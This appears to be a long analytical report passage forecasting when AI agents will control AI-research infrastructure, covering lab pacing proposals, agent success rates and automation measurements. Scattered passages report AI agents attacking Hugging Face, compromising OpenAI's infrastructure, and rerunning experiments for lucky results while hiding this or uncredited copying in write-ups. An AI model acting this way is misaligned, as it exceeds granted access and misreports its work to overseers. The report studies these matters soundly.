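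On this view, the speed of the handover depends on how quickly people and organisations adopt AI. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and in those fields Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to trail ability by decades because of institutions, organisations and regulation. In remarks published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, Narayanan cited Sam Altman's figures for ChatGPT, which showed that only 7% of paying users and fewer than 1% of free users had been using its reasoning models on a given day, although those models were more capable. He and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception.

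AI developers look like the hardest case for this theory. The company that trains the agent also owns the cluster and employs the engineers who use both, so it has no customer to persuade and usually no regulator to wait for. Narayanan seems to recognise part of this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his 2026 keynote at a leading machine learning conference, where he said it was perhaps ironic that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt.

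The theory is more plausible when applied to particular decisions inside a company. A developer can hand over small, reversible jobs within weeks. Large training runs and access to model weights are closer to the safety-critical uses that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, since a stolen set of weights can't be recalled. A company might keep requiring human approval for these for years after its agents could do without it. Slow diffusion could therefore delay broad control even if it hardly delays the automation of everyday research, but "decades" seems too long when rival companies are making the same decision.

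### Ord's expected slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, is cautious for a different reason. He thinks the methods behind recent progress may be running out of easy gains. In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicted only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Much of the improvement in recent models has come from reinforcement learning and from longer reasoning before they answer. Ord estimated that developers could increase the computing they use for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched what they use for pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. He thought they could afford perhaps another tenfold increase after that. Each increase beyond that would be a major expense. Longer reasoning is also expensive to scale up, because developers pay for it every time the model runs.

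A test that ignores cost can hide this. Ord wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising partly because people spent more on each attempt. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises his fuller argument that much of the apparent progress in agents reflects drastically higher spending, and that performance per dollar has improved far more slowly. He also thinks benchmarks have become less representative. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so models improve most at the kinds of task in benchmarks.

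The cost argument is weaker for AI research than for most other work. Few employers can afford an agent that costs more than an engineer, but a company that hopes to overtake its rivals might pay for thousands. Ord also acknowledges that new ideas for scaling, better engineering or many new chips could keep progress going.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord puts the median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks everyone's forecast should be similarly wide because experts continue to disagree. If such AI arrived within two years, he would bet that a company had recklessly set off recursive self-improvement. His forecast therefore allows for an early handover despite its late median, and he wants governments to prepare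 for both early and late arrival.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters who expected slow progress on AI tests have a poor record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted scores on several benchmarks and the year in which an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That happened in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts in the field had given it an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Across all the tournament's resolved questions, which also covered climate and weapons, forecasters did no better than a simple rule that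 extended the current trend.

The newer panel has made the same kind of mistake. Late in 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The jump was smaller than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, and earlier models had between them already solved three of the five that GPT-5.2 got right. In spring 2026, the experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a value of 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

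Their record on other questions is better. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, from 2023, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark results but slightly overestimated economic indicators, though the overestimate was small enough to be chance. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly this pattern. The record is a strong reason to doubt forecasts that agents will become capable late, but a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts that organisations will be slow to use them. The most skeptical claims are also the hardest to check, since nobody can yet score a prediction of a decades-long lag or of a slowdown that begins in 2027.

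The panel's forecasts have shifted towards faster progress. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. But the panel's dates for general AI predate METR's October assessment of Anthropic, which prompted the AI Futures Project's November revision. Kwa's 2032 date is older still, and his LessWrong page showed no newer forecast on 6 November. His July estimate suggests that a revision might move the date earlier. The February model assumed that in January AI's help was equivalent to having 1.3 to 2 times as many researchers. By July, he thought each researcher at Anthropic was getting about 2.5 times as much done. These measures differ, but doubling researchers' speed generally helps more than doubling their number, so Anthropic was probably already above the model's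 starting range.

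## The case that developers and governments will set the pace

Early and late forecasts disagree mostly about what agents will be able to do and how quickly companies will learn to use them. A third view is that people normally decide whether an agent gets access to a cluster, so the date of a handover depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet, which can't be predicted from trends in ability.

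People can hold this view and still expect capable agents soon. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The proposal is consistent with the group's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because that forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### What the developers have proposed

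In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for a way to slow AI development that companies could verify. Clark, whose own forecast is among the earliest, wrote it with his colleague Marina Favaro. They argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and expected Anthropic to do so if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark left those terms open.

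Employees of the leading AI companies followed on 28 July with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted mechanisms for later use and did not ask for a slowdown now. The signatories said they wanted outside help because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

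Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further in September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the current path leads to recursive self-improvement and that people need to make "a conscious choice" about how to proceed. They can strengthen safety methods alongside the models and keep people involved, or coordinate to slow development. He favours doing both. His main worry is that OpenAI is losing its best way to check on its models, which is to monitor the reasoning they write out as they work. He expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much developers can trust their monitoring. If he is right, companies will increasingly decide what to hand over to models based on how far they trust them, rather than on how skilled the models are.

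OpenAI has adopted a similar principle, that confidence in safety must increasingly "set the pace" of AI progress. One way to apply it is through safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one before a large training run would put the burden of proof on the developer to show that the run is safe. Pachocki wants developers to build up such cases for more capable systems, and laws or international bodies to turn today's voluntary safety policies into mandatory standards. OpenAI already required its GPT-6 Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, before wider use inside the company.

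Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the most detailed plan for slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that democratic countries and their AI companies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not ask companies to stop training. He thought a 2023 call to slow down had made little sense because models were then too weak to study for these dangers, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

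*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added five principles for legislation in November, including one on how soon a new model may be used for AI research. Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

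The effect depends on how quickly one model follows another. Suppose training takes three months and each model must help build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by about 67% to 100%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because older models could keep working in the meantime. But even if faster research cut training time to almost nothing, a 90-day wait would allow at most four such cycles a year.

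### From permissions to dates

The argument behind these proposals has four premises:

1. An agent can operate research infrastructure only with permissions that people have given it.
2. Those people can withhold, narrow or withdraw the permissions, and governments can order them to.
3. They have good reason to do so until someone can show that agents will use the permissions as intended.
4. They will act on that reason even when it costs them research time.

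Agents could therefore gain broad control well after they are able to do the work, because the timing also depends on what developers and governments decide.

Agents may not always need permission to gain control of infrastructure. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Pachocki expects agents to become able to break into all but the most secure systems. A company with strict permission lists could therefore still lose control of a cluster if its security were too weak to enforce them.

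Developers may also see safety as a reason to give AI systems more access. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular because it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. OpenAI also hopes that automated researchers will work on alignment, which would presumably require access to models and computing, so a safety team might ask for permissions that a security team wants to refuse.

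Critics mostly dispute the prediction that companies will accept the disadvantages of waiting. Supporters can show that restraint is possible, but their prediction of a later date for AI control of research infrastructure depends on companies sustaining that restraint for years.

### Why competition makes restraint unstable

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. The table gives invented values for one company's outcomes, where higher is better.

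| | Its rival slows down | Its rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| The company keeps racing | 4 | 1 |

Racing beats slowing down in both columns, so both companies race and each gets 1 instead of 3. How tempting it is to race depends on how close the rivals are. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that chose to wait 90 days could lose most of its lead over its nearest rival.

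Anthropic's own policy reflects this pressure. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it must have before it develops or releases more capable models. In February 2026, the company dropped its unilateral pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Four months later, Anthropic called for a way to slow down jointly. These actions match the table's prediction for a company that would prefer joint restraint but doesn't expect it, though critics can also read them as hypocrisy.

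OpenAI has a similar exception. Its safety framework permits adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to The Rundown AI. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes a slowdown, made a more pointed objection in a thread that Willison (2026) quotes. He argued that a company that has the best model and wants to slow down should stop its own staff from using that model. Anthropic was doing the opposite by letting its top model do frontier AI research. Its later 14-day rule partly meets this objection, but only for two weeks per model.

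Other critics doubt that the appeals are sincere. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the June appeal came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. But motives matter less here than conduct under pressure, because even a sincere company could give its agents wider permissions when a rival overtakes it.

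Governments could change the incentives, but the two that matter most, the United States and China, have shown little interest in a joint slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an issue of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that President Trump rejected the idea after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had paired his call for cooperation with tighter limits on selling chips to China, so Xi's hostile reply was unsurprising.

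US officials had nevertheless held back particular models weeks before. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings. The government was evidently willing to interfere with individual products but refused to slow the field. Delaying a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research, so these measures are weak evidence that the government would restrict agents' permissions.

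### How verification could change the incentives

Supporters reply that companies race partly because they can't tell whether their rivals have stopped. Suppose both companies in the table have agreed to slow down, and one considers cheating. If its rival has a chance *p* of noticing, and would then race too, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* is above one-third.

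The more sole leadership is worth, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter cheating. If sole leadership were worth 10 instead of 4, the rival would need more than a 78% chance of noticing. Favaro and Clark think the incentive to cheat would be enormous, because whoever continued in secret could take the lead. They also warn that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. An agreement would therefore need very reliable inspection, and the nuclear treaties they cite as precedents took decades to build.

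Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to provide some of it sooner. They would work inside a company, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and check whether it follows its stated practices. Rules about agents' permissions should suit this kind of inspection, because a scheduler can record who or what started each job. But evaluators would need to know about every cluster, because a company could break the rules on a secret one and still show clean records for the others.

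Altman agreed to match Anthropic's commitment, which is some evidence that one company's restraint can lead another to follow. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither company has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators who see only part of a company's work are less likely to notice a breach than the original promise suggested.

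Even with good inspection, companies would still have to trust each other, because a company that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Inspection can keep an agreement stable, but someone first has to bring the agreement about, and Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties without government support. He now thinks that only a law can ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also asked Congress for such rules. A US law could bind the American companies, but not their Chinese competitors. Amodei answers that export controls would protect the American lead while the companies slowed down.

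### Permissions that lag, and that sometimes fall

If people's decisions set the pace, agents' permissions should lag behind their abilities. Slow diffusion would also cause a lag, but it should affect harmless work as well as dangerous work. If developers are choosing carefully, the lag should mainly affect risky permissions.

Incidents provide a clearer test of whether developers are making choices about risk. If they are, permissions should fall after a serious incident and stay lower until the developer has better safeguards. Neither the case for 2028 nor the case for slow diffusion gives a reason for permissions to fall, because an accident doesn't make agents less capable or staff less able to use them. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down the service that gave models their containers for training and later restored it with more restrictions, which fits the prediction.

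A temporary fall in access would not delay the handover into the 2030s. If companies restored the old permissions within weeks whenever a rival kept going, they would delay the handover only by weeks, and competition would still be setting the pace. Stronger evidence that developers and governments will set the pace would be restrictions that companies kept even when a rival advanced, or that they adopted before anything went wrong. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks may be an example of such an early restriction, since Amodei says that no incident prompted it.

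Release dates are a poor guide to how fast AI systems are being given access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. If he is right, outsiders could see fewer new products while agents inside the companies gain wider permissions.

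## How much research work agents can finish unaided

Forecasters who expect an early handover and those who expect a late one disagree first about what agents can do in real research, where nobody has tidied up the task beforehand. In November 2026, OpenAI published internal estimates that in October its agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

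Both rates at least doubled in seven months, which supports predictions of rapid progress. But in October the agents still failed at most of these tasks, even though the company using them had built them.

### How OpenAI grades its agents

OpenAI's September report, which the November one updates, describes an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judges whether other agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI groups the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would have needed, and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain. It also drops any point on its success-rate chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

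Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look more capable than they are. Agents do best at tasks they can check for themselves, and they can often check tasks with a clear outcome, such as fixing a program that crashes. The task lengths are also less reliable than METR's, because OpenAI only estimates how long people would take.

The September and November figures aren't directly comparable, because a task in September could count as a success even if a person had stepped in, while the November rates are for agents working on their own.

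Requests for help at OpenAI provide evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the company's main technical help channels.

### Which kinds of work agents can do

The rates behind these averages vary widely. The table combines the rates OpenAI highlighted with others from the same report. Those others appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some categories are much broader than others.

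| Kind of work | Share of tasks agents finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models and serves them to users | 25% |

For control of infrastructure, the most important difference is between monitoring runs and launching them. An agent can monitor a run with permission only to read its logs, but to launch one it must be able to use the cluster's computing power. At the rate in the table, about two in three launches would go wrong if a company let agents launch runs and had people review them the next morning, the third step of the scale. A success rate counts every failure equally, but many of these would waste little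 computing time, because a job with a typing error usually crashes in its first minute. The failures that waste a lot are runs that look healthy for a week and turn out to have used the wrong data.

Monitoring runs could give agents influence before they can operate the cluster. An engineer who stops watching a run depends on what the agent tells her, and agents fail at about one monitoring task in five. She can't easily tell which tasks they failed without reading the logs herself. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's researchers often have to supervise agents closely because work that looks finished can contain mistakes.

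The low rate for serving code also limits how far a company could do without its engineers, because the agents themselves depend on the serving systems they are worst at programming.

### Extending the trend to 90%

The following extrapolation is only an illustration, because two measurements can't show whether a trend is steady. It assumes that the odds of success, meaning the number of successes per failure, keep multiplying at a constant rate (a straight line in log-odds). On the shorter tasks, the odds rose 2.9-fold in seven months, from 0.30 (a 23% success rate) to 0.85 (46%). A 90% success rate means odds of 9, which is another 10.6-fold increase and would take almost 16 more months at the same rate.

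| Task length | Odds in March 2026 | Odds in October 2026 | Reaches 90% | Reaches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 0.30 | 0.85 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 0.15 | 0.54 | January 2028 | November 2028 |

The success rate at both task lengths would reach 90% around early 2028, close to OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Reaching the 98% that METR thinks some tasks need would take most of another year.

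However, these lines cross at about 87% in December 2027, after which agents would do better on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. That is implausible, so at least one of the two rates of improvement can't last. The dates are also sensitive to small errors. If the true October rate on the shorter tasks were 40% instead of 46%, agents would reach 90% in September 2028, seven months later than projected.

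OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). This effect could be large. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, agents would finish 52% of them at the rates above. If three-quarters were monitoring tasks, agents would finish about 66% without any improvement in the model.

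OpenAI's September report gives some reason to suspect such a shift. It found that use of agents grew notably between January and August for technical help and monitoring runs, both of which they do well. But it also found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. Without March success rates for each kind of work, outsiders can't tell which effect was larger.

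The classifier's errors matter more as the success rate approaches 100%. If it mislabeled 10% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes, a true rate of 45% would show up as 46%, which is harmless. But flawless agents would score only 90%, so the last part of the trend would be impossible to measure.

The remaining tasks may also be harder than the ones agents have already mastered. Projecting a steady rise in the odds means assuming that each improvement is as easy as the last. That assumption could be wrong if most of the failures left by 2027 are in serving code, or in tasks where the agent has to decide what is worth doing. But better agents might help build their successors sooner, and progress would then be faster than the trend.

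### Whole research projects

An OpenAI researcher who gives an agent a task has already decided what is worth doing and can judge the result. Two groups tested agents that had to do the whole project themselves.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test in which Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage that turns a model that can predict text into a useful product. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one chip). Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-invented technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

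Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. By a generous measure, Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains due to luck, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from methods Sol had already learned.

The agents had obtained the lucky gains by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their records show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the extra runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its own. Owen and Bye don't know whether to call this cheating or confusion, but either way a person would have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating.

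The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try don't work. A fairer test would give several researchers the same task and budget and count their failures too.

But agents also fell short when they knew the answer. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. Fable 5 didn't match it either when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Agents evidently had trouble both thinking of a research idea and carrying it out.

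In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

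The reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the reviewers found some of the directions the agents proposed impressive, but the agents soon abandoned those directions because of tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

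The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviews warned them about many of the problems that the human reviewers found later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results. GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the same questions with OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had also argued publicly that AI would spread slowly. To let others check, Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews. They also released the agent's paper and logs for the one project whose original paper had since become public. The scores were so low that bias seems unlikely to have changed the verdict. A bigger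 weakness is that the study covers only two papers.

AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2, a system built by the company Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider such results weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

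Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, and OpenAI's report offers weak evidence that agents are starting to contribute ideas. The researchers who worked on pre-training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that the pre-training researchers had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and that one of them credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few staff members' recollections, but they suggest that agents contribute through discussion before they can run a project alone.

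### Work that is easy to check

Research work is easy to check when an agent can find out quickly and cheaply, without a person, whether it has succeeded, and hard to check when that requires an expensive experiment or depends on judgement. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks, while people at work often have unclear goals and may disagree about whether a job was done well.

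According to Redwood Research, the difference has such a large effect because an agent can write a set of tests for a program, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat this for weeks. An early bad decision does little harm because a later test exposes it. Companies can also use these automatic checks in training.

The Redwood post reports a test of this on two software projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of it, with an hour or two of written guidance at the start and occasional reminders. On a difficult AI research task, the same setup made a few days' to slightly over a week's progress. Like the software projects, this task was easy to check, but other people had already optimised the program, so the agent needed good ideas, and it mostly tried small adjustments.

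METR found something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive*, METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. Volunteers had already made 82 improvements and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The best agents made training only about 1% to 1.5% faster. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Training time is easy to measure, so having results that are easy to check evidently isn't enough for agents to make large gains once most of the obvious improvements are gone.

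Tests also miss things that people care about. METR found that project maintainers would reject many code changes that pass the automated tests. The code from Redwood's large projects was also low quality, although the post's author later found ways that would probably have made it mostly acceptable. A company that counts passed tests may therefore overestimate how ready its agents are.

PostTrainBench, one of the tests that Clark cited, is closer to everyday AI research. An agent gets a small language model, a single chip and ten hours to improve the model by any method, with no starter code or human help. The final score averages results from four models and seven benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*. The software company Maxim AI reports in its *PostTrainBench* that the models score 7.5% before an agent trains them.

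In April, agents' best scores were 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human teams trained. The agents were further behind than these scores suggest, because the untrained models do badly partly by giving answers in the wrong format, and correcting this is enough to raise the score to roughly 30%. *To Train or To Game*, from the newsletter thinkingaides, adds that showing the models a few examples, without any training, gives 18.1%. Measured from that baseline, a score of 28% covers only about 30% of the distance to the human teams. The rest requires harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model.

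OpenAI has since judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to do so. The tests behind this decision included diagnosing why real OpenAI experiments had failed, writing fast programs for its chips, a version of the NanoGPT task and a shorter PostTrainBench. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls the improvement on NanoGPT a huge jump, so METR's result may already be out of date. But all of these tests have answers that OpenAI can score. They are good evidence that agents can do more of the engineering, but little evidence about whether agents would have handled Kirgis's open-ended questions any better.

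Redwood's account also fits much of the pattern in OpenAI's success rates. It lists building training environments as work that may be hard to check, because a flawed environment can look reasonable, and OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of those tasks. It describes software that runs across many machines at once as difficult to build step by step, which may explain the 25% success rate for serving code. It estimates that most research at AI companies is either expensive to check or requires judgement. The author therefore put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, despite finding the software results impressive.

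Most of these findings are compatible. Agents can finish many pieces of research that a person has defined, and can do work that would take a person months when a computer can check their answers. They are bad at choosing the question, noticing that an approach has failed and deciding when the work is good enough. A company could use such agents to run much of its infrastructure, as long as people kept choosing the experiments and checking the results.

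### Hours at OpenAI and hours at METR

OpenAI's success rates and METR's time horizons are the hardest results to reconcile. In his November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. He had adjusted this upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. Google's figures give about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's series would be 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

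This factor of 33 looks much worse than Redwood's estimate that horizons on ordinary company work are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. It is about five doublings, which at four months each would delay a one-month 80% horizon from February 2028 to about October 2029.

Part of the difference may come from whose hours are counted. METR timed skilled people who were new to the code, and Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. An hour of work at OpenAI could then correspond to as many as ten hours in METR's tests. That would reduce the factor of 33 to about three, so Naam and Redwood may disagree less than they seem to. The later date is still the better guide for a company that wants to replace a month of its own experts' work, because that month is measured in experts' hours.

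Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. This slow growth is compatible with the doubling of success on two-to-four-hour tasks. If agents fail some short tasks because the instructions are vague or the code is unfamiliar, they can get much better at long tasks while still failing more than one short task in five. A company that wants to stop reviewing routine work needs agents to complete those short tasks correctly almost every time.

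## How much research work has already been delegated

AI companies have delegated a lot of research work without waiting for agents to become that reliable. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, agents ran for about three times as many hours as researchers worked. Delegation is clearly growing fast, but it is much harder to tell how much authority agents have been given, because the companies mostly count what agents do and publish little about what people still have to approve.

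### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three things the company now tracks: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch AI's 0-to-5 ratings to the company's own work. At level 3, AI "collaborates" on a task, doing large parts of it under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads" and a person mostly supervises.

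In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Claude collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work and led about a quarter. None of the work was fully autonomous (level 5).

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had done, based on internal records that included Slack messages. The ratings depend on what people wrote about the work. If a researcher rewrites half of an agent's program and reports only that the program is finished, the model may give Claude too much credit. The index could also be too low, because agents probably do many small jobs that nobody mentions.

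The low February figure is some evidence that the rater wasn't too generous. If it had wrongly counted one in ten collaborative tasks as led by Claude, and half of February's work was already collaborative, the index would have been at least 5% that month. This check works only if the same model rated both months by the same standard. That seems likely because the index goes back to August 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), and Anthropic presumably rated the older records afterwards.

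Even if the rater made no mistakes, the index could make the change look more sudden than it was, because it counts only work that Claude leads, not work on which it collaborates. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of Anthropic's research into that category within months.

The speed is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues date the 1% reading to March instead of February, which would shorten the rise to five months. Anthropic plans to update its measurements regularly, but EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) was still using the August figure on 17 October. Two readings are too few to show the shape of the index's growth. If the index keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead 90% of the work in late 2027. If the odds instead keep multiplying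 at the rate implied by 1% in February and 26% in August, it will reach 90% in early 2027.

### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025.

Most of Claude's code probably didn't replace code that people would have written. Engineers were merging about eight times as much code as in 2024, so even if Claude had written every line, an eighth of it would have matched the amount people used to write, and the rest would have been additional. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that engineers have handed over 80% of their programming.

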